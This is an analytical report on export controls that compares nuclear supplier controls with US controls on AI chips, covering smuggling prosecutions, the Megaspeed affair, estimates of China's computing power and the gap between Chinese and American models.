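Centrifuge operators need pressure transducers, which measure the gas pressure inside the machines. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list includes those that resist corrosion by uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. MKS Instruments in Massachusetts makes these transducers, mostly for customers such as chip factories.

According to American court records, the Chinese businessman Sihai Cheng supplied parts to an Iranian company from 2005 to 2012, including more than 1,000 MKS transducers from 2009 onwards. Qiang Hu, who worked at MKS's Shanghai subsidiary, helped him. Hu and others shipped the transducers under genuine US export licences, either obtained by naming false buyers or issued for other customers.

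Prosecutors cited published photographs of Iran's Natanz enrichment plant that show MKS transducers on the centrifuges. By the time anyone could see the instruments there, the controls had failed. Police arrested Hu when he visited Massachusetts in May 2012, and he received a sentence of almost three years. British police arrested Cheng in London in 2014. He pleaded guilty in the United States and received a nine-year sentence.

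### Chip smuggling in American courts

In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company had pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. Hsu admitted exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The scheme relied on false labels and descriptions. His company received more than $50 million in transfers from China. Prosecutors separately charged two other men.

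On the day of that announcement, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. Hsu's exports were still illegal because he had no licence. But a foreign customs officer might reasonably ask why a chip is dangerous enough to seize one week and acceptable to license the next, a question officials seldom have to answer about centrifuge parts.

A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men linked to the American server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, the indictment alleges that they sold servers to a "pass-through" company in South-East Asia that sent them on to China. Supermicro is not a defendant. PC Gamer's *The co-founder of a major datacenter company has been charged with smuggling*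 reports that the company said the alleged conduct broke its policy.

The indictment specifies diversions to China worth more than $510 million between April and May 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Super Micro AI accelerator smuggling scandal*. Many headlines put the value of the smuggling at $2.5 billion, which is the value of everything the intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025. If the allegations are true, the total smuggled lies somewhere between the two figures.

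The accused allegedly used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. PC Gamer reports that the dummies stayed in the United States, but Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says the South-East Asian company prepared them. The second account makes more sense, because an inspector would look for the servers at the declared buyer's premises. It also shows the weakness of end-use checks in which nobody opens a server or sees it running. Surveillance cameras in the building reportedly filmed workers preparing the dummies, and this footage was better evidence than the labels.

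Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw denies the charges, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. In 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through the United Arab Emirates.

The newest large case is still an allegation. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced on 1 October that Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles, faced three charges over more than $300 million worth of servers. Prosecutors say he used false paperwork and routed the servers through third countries. An FBI official went further, saying Lui had allegedly sold the equipment to the Chinese government.

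### The fraud case in Singapore

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The case involves about $390 million in transactions. According to the charges, the men lied to the suppliers about who would ultimately receive the servers, in some cases as early as 2023. Singapore's law minister said the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip, that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers, and that the equipment had gone on to Malaysia.

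The charge was fraud because Singapore does not enforce another country's unilateral export controls. It enforces its own list, which follows the regimes' lists, and those have never included AI chips. Prosecutors therefore had to allege a false statement to a supplier, which is a crime in Singapore whatever the goods are. If the buyer had told the suppliers the truth and they had sold the servers anyway, there would have been no fraud to prosecute.

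If a shared control list covered AI chips, an officer in Singapore who found an undeclared chip could act under local law, as they already can with a centrifuge part, even if no American or European company had complained. Without a listing, the officer may first have to establish what the buyer promised to a seller on another continent.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, buys Nvidia hardware and rents out its computing power in South-East Asia, including to large Chinese companies. According to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026), it was called 7Road International until March 2023 and then bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia products within a few years. In a letter to the commerce secretary, US senator Tom Cotton (2025) described Megaspeed as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese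 government and asked who was helping it avoid the controls.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. According to Raj's *Explained*, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. The Justice Department later opened a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and an internal inquiry by Nvidia found no evidence of diversion. As of early December 2026, no court has found that any of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Washington had long tolerated the renting of such chips to Chinese companies abroad, although BIS now reads its older rules more strictly.

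Singapore started its investigation in February 2025 without knowing about the American one. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), it learned of the US interest only on 24 June, when BIS carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed. Alice Huang, a former chief executive of the company, attended the check. Police questioned her the same day and took her passport.

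In July 2025 Singapore asked American officials to help it get cooperation from Supermicro, which had supplied servers. It repeated its requests to the Justice Department and the FBI from September, but says it received only limited information, according to *MHA*, a report in Singapore's Malay-language newspaper, Berita Harian. In February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence of an offence by Huang. They returned her passport, and she left. Singapore gave her a warning and barred her from returning because it judged she had played down her role in the company. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue, but none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiries began.

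This is Singapore's account, and the American investigators may have had reasons to protect their evidence. But two friendly governments had been investigating the same company for months, and one did not know about the other's investigation. In the Khan case, by contrast, American, British, German and Italian officials cooperated closely enough to divert a ship.

The affair became a crisis at Nvidia in November 2026, after reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of working for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for a closed-door briefing on 5 November. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that he resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November.

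On the same day, BIS put Megaspeed and six firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The stated reason was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). BIS will apply a presumption of denial to any licence application (Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026). A listing requires much less proof than a conviction, so officials can use it while a criminal case is still open.

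Even so, the listing came seventeen months after the check in Singapore. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted it for months but that "commerce has the pen", according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts said that the Commerce Department still owed Congress an explanation. Until the listing, any supplier that had not chosen to stop selling to Megaspeed, as Nvidia had, could continue unless another rule prevented it.

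Other warning signs required no secret intelligence. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) found that Megaspeed's unusual international presence included empty offices, which were a good reason to visit its data centres.

### Estimates of how many chips reached China

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly. The most widely cited estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It puts the number smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Grunewald and Fist relied heavily on press reports and their own judgement of how much smuggling such reports miss. The upper end of the range is more than ten times the lower end, so the median is better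 read as a rough guess.

| Basis | Period | Value or quantity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist's estimate | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Depends on assumptions about unseen sales |
| Financial Times review of contracts, company filings and interviews | Three months in 2025 | At least $1 billion | Covers only the sales that reporters could trace |
| The Gatekeeper, Supermicro and Lui cases | Mostly 2024–25 | At least $970 million | Mostly allegations, and only cases that investigators found |

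The Financial Times found that many of the chips on sale in China were B200s, which are newer and faster than the H100. If a server with eight B200s costs about $500,000, $1 billion would buy 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. At 16,000 chips a quarter, about 64,000 a year would reach China, which is below the 2024 median but within the range.

If the allegations are true, the court cases give a minimum for the amount smuggled. At about $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, $970 million would buy about 3,200 servers, containing 26,000 chips. Servers with newer chips cost more, so the actual number of chips may be lower. Adding the court total to the newspaper's could count the Supermicro shipments of April and May 2025 twice.

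These figures count only physical shipments, not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Tang and Tran warn that if governments restrict cloud access while some chips remain obtainable, companies that would have rented chips may try to buy them instead, legally or illegally. The remote access rule of November 2026 could therefore increase smuggling even if it achieves its purpose.

### Why one seizure matters less for chips

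A centrifuge programme needs many different parts. Suppose a state has to import ten kinds of part it can't make, each in a single shipment, and customs officers stop one shipment in five. The chance that all ten arrive is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. If any one kind is missing, the machines don't work, and the buyer has to find another supplier, who may already be under surveillance.

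If authorities seize one in five shipments, a company that sends ten shipments of identical servers for an AI cluster will receive eight on average, and it can use all of them. It loses a fifth of the computing power it shipped and can order more.

The smuggler can also include the losses in the price. If officers seize a share *p* of the goods, the price has to cover the cost of the lost servers too:

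Break-even price = purchase cost ÷ (1 − *p*)

Ignoring freight and other expenses, a smuggler who loses one shipment in ten needs a markup of about 11 per cent to break even. The Financial Times reported that B200 servers sold in China for about 50 per cent more than in the United States. At that markup, a smuggler would lose money only if officers seized more than a third of shipments. The threat of prison may deter sellers more than the loss of goods, at least if they live in a country that will arrest them.

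| | Nuclear procurement | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Items needed | About 5,000 early centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, each with roughly 100 parts | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips |
| Value per kilogram | Tens of dollars for special steel; far more for instruments | About $2,300 for a server with eight H100s |
| Lawful buyers | Few for complete centrifuges; many for some dual-use parts | Thousands of companies, universities and public bodies |
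| Distinctiveness | High for finished rotors, low for semi-finished parts | Low, since legal and smuggled servers are the same product |
| Intelligence services | Often central, as in the Khan case | Less visible so far; tips, company records and journalists matter more in the public cases |
| Penalties | From a pardon for Khan to nine years for Cheng | Up to 20 years for conspiring to break US export law |
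| Effect of one seizure | Can delay a project for months or years | Usually reduces the buyer's computing power |

Assuming a server weighs about 130 kilograms and costs $300,000, it is worth about $2,300 per kilogram. A few crates on an ordinary cargo flight can therefore hold several million dollars' worth of chips, whereas the ship BBC China carried five containers of parts for a contract worth $3.4 million.

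Nuclear export controls have had limited success. Pakistan built a bomb despite them, and Iran kept building centrifuges after many seizures and arrests. The controls usually gained governments time. Chip controls may do the same, but mainly by making it slow and expensive to collect large numbers of chips.

Smuggled servers are also hard to maintain, a disadvantage that centrifuge parts lack. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and a company on the Entity List has trouble getting spare parts and updates. A buyer can still run the servers for years, but it gradually loses capacity as they fail.

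### Existing networks that could help

Governments built several enforcement networks because of nuclear smuggling, and some of them could help with chips.

| Network | Legal mandate | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation Security Initiative | Political commitment of 2003; no new legal powers | No common budget; each government pays for its own operations |
| Customs cooperation | Founding treaty of the World Customs Organization, and bilateral assistance agreements | Members' contributions, donors and national customs budgets |
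| Resolution 1540 | Binding on all UN members since 2004, for weapons of mass destruction | UN budget for the committee's experts; donations for much of the assistance |
| US training for foreign officials | Foreign Assistance Act | Roughly $60–70 million a year in the early 2020s; uncertain since the aid freeze of January 2025 |
| Company tip-offs | Mostly voluntary under US export law | Companies pay for compliance; BIS investigates from its own budget |

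More than 100 governments have joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, agreeing to help stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials. Many accounts credit it with the seizure on the BBC China, though John Wolf, a senior State Department official at the time, said the operation was separate. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand take part, but China, Indonesia and Brazil do not. Members could use the initiative's contacts and exercises to help stop a chip shipment, but its mandate would cover the shipment only if it were linked to weapons of mass destruction. The initiative also specialises in ships, while servers can travel by air.

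Customs cooperation is a better fit because most of it applies even when the goods are not weapons-related. The World Customs Organization has more than 180 members, including China but not Taiwan, and many governments have agreed to help each other investigate customs offences. Falsely describing goods on a customs declaration is usually an offence, whatever the goods are. Customs officers could compare export records with import records and look for servers that left one country but never arrived in the other. International tariff codes make this harder because they group AI servers with ordinary computers, so governments would have to add their own codes or exchange model numbers.

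Resolution 1540 has the strongest legal force but the narrowest use. It requires every state to control the export, transit and transshipment of "related materials", which include goods on national control lists that could be used to make or deliver weapons of mass destruction. A government could argue that an AI chip on its own list qualifies because weapons designers use computers. That argument would be hard to extend to chips that a cloud company uses to train a language model, and China could reject it in the Security Council.

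The resolution has nevertheless helped indirectly, by giving governments a reason to write modern export control laws. Malaysia had no comprehensive law of this kind when Scomi made the centrifuge parts, but it passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010. The act's catch-all provision, written mainly for weapons of mass destruction, is the legal basis for Malaysia's notice rule on American AI chips. The act is probably the most useful result of the Khan affair for controlling chips.

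American training programmes helped many governments write and enforce such laws. The largest, the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme, trains licensing officers, customs inspectors and prosecutors. Its instructors could add AI servers to their courses fairly cheaply. But trainees can use what they learn only if their country's law covers the chips, and personal contacts are as valuable as the lessons. The Commerce Department's reported cut in staff contact with foreign governments is therefore unhelpful, although no public evidence connects it with the limited help that Singapore says it received.

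Companies often see a suspicious order before any government does. The German vacuum equipment maker Leybold, whose products had ended up in several secret nuclear programmes, adopted a policy in the early 1990s of putting nonproliferation ahead of sales and worked closely with the authorities. This was easier for Leybold because such orders were a small part of its business. A salesperson who reports a suspicious chip customer may be giving up an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the Supermicro case, the accused also included the company's co-founder.

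BIS gives companies some credit in later cases if they report violations by others. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would pay informants a share of the resulting fines. Under such a law, a warehouse worker who noticed the dummy servers could have earned more by reporting them than by keeping quiet. BIS would need more investigators to follow up the tips, and foreign police would need fuller answers than Singapore says it received.

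## Measuring whether the controls work

Governments can count the servers they seize, the licences they refuse and the companies they blacklist, but these figures measure effort. Judging the controls' effect requires comparing what a buyer has with what it would have had without them, and nobody can observe the latter.

### What success would look like

Researchers can look at the same four things whether the aim is nonproliferation or strategic denial, but they need different figures.

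| Measure | For nonproliferation | For strategic denial |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Years until a new actor can build the weapon | Months or years between the rival and the leader |
| Cost | Extra money and risk of discovery | Extra money and electricity for the same computing |
| Quantity obtained | Whether the actor has enough for one weapon | The rival's share of the world's computing power |
| Quality of substitutes | Whether uncontrolled goods will do the job | How domestic chips compare with foreign ones |

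The number of AI chips a country can supply is a more useful measure of the controls than whether it can make an advanced chip. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are more about AI, which depends on very large amounts of computing power, than about semiconductors as such. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and some experts expect training to need millions by 2030. When Huawei released a phone with an advanced SMIC-made processor in 2023, many people in Washington took it as proof that the controls had failed, but a country can make a good phone chip and still be unable to supply chips on that scale.

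Judging a control only as a success or a failure can also miss harm it causes. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, criticises research on nuclear policy for using such a yes-or-no measure, because it leaves out dangerous reactions by the target. For example, a control might delay a programme by a year but also lead the government to double the programme's budget.

### Did supplier controls slow nuclear programmes?

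Experts disagree about how much a nuclear programme depends on foreign suppliers. At a Carnegie Endowment event (2010), Matthew Kroenig and David Albright said that countries seeking the bomb rarely build their programmes alone, and described how other states, companies and smuggling networks help them. If they are right, cutting off suppliers should slow a programme. R. Scott Kemp took nearly the opposite view in a 2014 paper. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thought that policymakers relied too much on restricting access to technology and were wrong to believe that only a few advanced industrial countries could manage without that access.

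The best-known cases fit both views to some extent. Pakistan went from its first large foreign orders to weapons-grade uranium in roughly a decade, when suppliers hardly coordinated their controls on dual-use goods. Iran received centrifuge technology from about 1987, shortly before controls became much tighter, and did not announce its first successful enrichment until 2006. Libya still had many of its centrifuge parts in boxes when it gave up its programme in 2003. Iraq turned partly to electromagnetic separation, a Second World War method that American scientists had described in published papers, and by 1991 it had not enriched enough uranium for a bomb.

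Controls may explain why Iran took longer than Pakistan, but Iran was also at war until 1988 and may have been in less of a hurry. Libya had few experienced engineers. Iraq changed course after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, so export controls were not the only reason it chose an old method.

A historian can better estimate a control's effect by tracing a single part through a programme's records. But a late part delays the programme only if everything else is ready. If special steel arrives a year late and the builders need another eighteen months to finish the plant, the control has not delayed the programme.

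In the statistical study *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, Petrovics (2018) combined 14 datasets into more than 8,000 observations from 1945 to 2012, each covering one country in one year. The most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. Petrovics advises governments to reduce a country's demand for nuclear weapons rather than its capability. The analysis covers nuclear policy tools in general, so it does not isolate the effect of export controls.

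A study of export controls alone would have to account for selection bias. Suppliers are strictest with governments they already suspect, so the most restricted countries will include many of those most determined to acquire the technology. A simple comparison between countries could make the controls look useless or even harmful when they had caused delays.

Controls can also get too much credit. Volpe (2015) points out in *Proliferation Persuasion* that few countries have acquired the technology to make fissile material, and that most of those have delayed or decided against building weapons. Some of the countries that suppliers refused might not have built a bomb even with the technology.

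Any delay also depends on who else is selling. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, accepts that traditional nonproliferation tools may slow a weapons programme, make it more expensive or stigmatise it, but finds that they have had little effect on secondary suppliers such as North Korea, which developed missiles and then exported them. Smugglers also adapt, and *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that policymakers usually react to new smuggling methods instead of anticipating them. Supplier controls probably did slow several nuclear programmes, but none of this work reliably estimates by how many years.

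### Three lessons from CoCom

CoCom is a closer precedent for controls on China because its target was also a major power. Lind and Mastanduno drew three lessons from it in the Texas National Security Review in September 2025.

Control lists grow. In the 1970s, American officials began to restrict the knowledge needed to make products as well as the products. A 1976 report for the Pentagon argued that even commercial computers could improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology. In the 1980s, the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists were harder to enforce. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow.

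Their second lesson is that the Soviet Union got much of the technology anyway. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the country had. This figure is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because it leaves out the technology the Soviets tried to get but could not. If controls close the legal routes, theft will account for a larger share of what still gets through.

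Estimates of the American lead are also uncertain. The Defense Department used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 1978 estimate by Mountain, the department's own export control director, who put the lead at two to five years. The department also wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to emphasise Soviet gains.

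The third lesson is that controls divide allies. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to foreign companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to fulfil the contracts, and the embargo hardly affected the Soviet Union. Lind and Mastanduno expect worse disputes over China, which is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They advise against a formal new regime like the one Wolf and Weinstein proposed, since it could force a country such as South Korea to choose a side.

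The history supports the first and third lessons well. The second is harder to apply to China, because the Soviet economy was so bad at absorbing foreign technology. Soviet managers, for example, made British exporters of chemical equipment rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to turn the valve three times counterclockwise with both hands. Chinese companies' success with batteries and solar panels shows that they don't have this problem.

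Some of the article's evidence on chips is less convincing. It presents DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 as a sign that the controls were failing, but R1 builds on V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s. R1 is therefore better evidence that BIS set its first threshold badly than that China can do without foreign chips.

### China's share of computing power

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, but researchers can use it to add up a country's chips.

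*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to put the share that has ended up in China since 2022 at about 10 per cent. The two estimates use different methods, so the difference between them does not mean that China's share doubled in 2026.

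The 5 per cent figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes one analyst's attempt to include both, which put the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated 2.8 million from the computing work that China's AI industry does, without counting chips. The two analysts did not share their results until they had finished, but the second admits that both may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own data on Chinese computing clusters as lower-bound estimates because China's infrastructure is opaque.

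### How smuggling changes the result

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. It implies that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, and that the world had about 22 million.

To turn these figures into an effect, one has to assume how much China would have had without controls. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought a fifth of the world's total, or 4.4 million H100-equivalents. The reduction is then:

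Reduction = 1 − (known chips + smuggled chips) ÷ chips expected without controls

| Smuggled, in H100-equivalents | Total in China | Smuggled share of total | Reduction due to controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 million | 0% | 73% |
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% | 66% |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% | 58% |
| 1.6 million | 2.80 million | 57% | 36% |

As assumed smuggling rises from the low end of Epoch's range to the high end, the estimated reduction in China's share of the world's computing power falls from about two-thirds to about one-third. The estimate depends almost as much on how much China would have bought without the controls. With smuggling at the median, the reduction is 44 per cent if China would have had 15 per cent of the world's computing power, and 72 per cent if it would have had 30 per cent.

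None of these totals includes rented chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. If Chinese customers used a tenth of those, they had access to 900,000, which is more than the median estimate for smuggling. The remote access rule may reduce this access, but it is too recent for anyone to measure its effect.

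### What China can make itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide about as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will probably ship. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

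Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Of the other 750,000, Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates that Chinese production could supply enough for about 600,000 AI chips in 2026, but calls its figures highly uncertain.

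The Ascend's value as a substitute for Nvidia's chips depends on the task. At Epoch's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the Nvidia chip provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Huawei chip is therefore more competitive for generating text than for training. This fits DeepSeek's reported plans. According to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), the company wants at least 160,000 of these chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia and intends to use them to run models.

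Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. The same number of H100s would need about 113 megawatts, by the ratio in BIS's 2025 guidance. The site has 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

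### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than one might expect from these chip figures. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are Chinese open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that both models performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap between open and closed models had been 6 to 10 months.

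AISI tested the models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated networks that they had to attack without help. On one network, which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was already seven months old, so the headline range overstates how well it did on this test. AISI warns that the results cover only cyber capabilities and don't support conclusions about others. It also doesn't claim that open models will match the large improvements that two American models made in April 2026.

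The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a wider range of skills, using benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the American frontier. Its statistical method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of success.

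The measured gap between DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model was only about 2 months behind. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

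Chinese models can trail American ones by only several months even if Chinese developers have far less access to chips. If algorithms become five times as efficient each year, as Ball's estimate implies, a developer that waits eight months can match a given model with about a third of the computing power. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. A chip shortage may affect how many customers a company can serve more visibly than it affects its best model's test scores.

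### Three explanations for the gap

Analysts explain these figures in three ways, each of which leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | If Washington relaxes the controls | If Washington tightens them |
|---|---|---|
| The controls work but leak | Chinese companies buy many more foreign chips | Black-market prices rise and computing power grows more slowly |
| The controls speed up substitution | Foreign sales recover only partly, because buyers have switched | Chinese chips improve faster than they otherwise would |
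| The gap has other causes | Purchases change little | Purchases change little |

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls work and should stay. He worked on technology policy in the Biden White House while it was expanding the controls. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he rejects the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell to China, that the country is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Grunewald and Fist, in their paper for the think tank CNAS, give more weight to smuggling, which they judge "significantly undermines" the controls.

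High black-market prices support this first explanation, since buyers would not pay them if they could easily get enough chips elsewhere. The demand for licences also supports it. By May 2026, sellers had applied to export 3.4 million chips of the H200's class, with almost three times the computing power that China had from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Buyers may have asked for more than they expected to receive, but they evidently wanted more chips and had the money to buy them.

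The substitution argument here comes mainly from Lind and Mastanduno, who suggest that scarcity has pushed Chinese companies to write more efficient software and combine different kinds of chips, and that controls may speed up China's progress in the long run. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

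Huawei's growing output fits this argument, but the quality of its chips does not yet. Epoch expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, partly because China cannot buy the best lithography machines. That forecast could be wrong if Chinese toolmakers advance faster than expected. It is also hard to say how much of China's effort is a response to the controls, because Beijing set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the first US rule on AI chips.

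The third explanation is money and software. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch, so they have less to spend on chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. These problems may partly result from the controls, since a company with few chips can serve fewer paying customers. They also don't explain why buyers wanted millions of H200s.

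The first explanation best fits the evidence up to 2025, though substitution may matter more later. Testing the explanations has become harder because China now restricts imports too. When the United States allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, China discouraged its companies from buying it, and in 2026 it allowed H200 imports only case by case. A low number of Nvidia chips in China can therefore no longer be attributed to American policy alone.

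### What a delay is worth

A bomb programme needs a fixed amount of material. If controls delay the programme by five years, the country goes five more years without a bomb, and its government may abandon the effort in that time, as Libya's did. The controls lose most of their value once the country has the bomb.

New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and a new generation of chips arrives every one or two years. A country following the leader's path two years late would add only about a sixth as much capacity as the leader. Even a short delay can therefore put a rival far behind, but only if the controls keep up with each new generation.

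The rapid turnover also means stockpiles lose value, so controls may have little visible effect at first. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after BIS restricted the H800s it used, so the model is mostly evidence of what the company could buy before the 2023 rules.

If the aim is to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, however, the leader's progress matters less than when others reach the same level. AISI treats the 4-to-7-month gap as time for defenders to prepare before similar cyber capabilities become available without safeguards. Chip controls can account for only part of that time, since open models would probably trail the best closed ones even without the controls.
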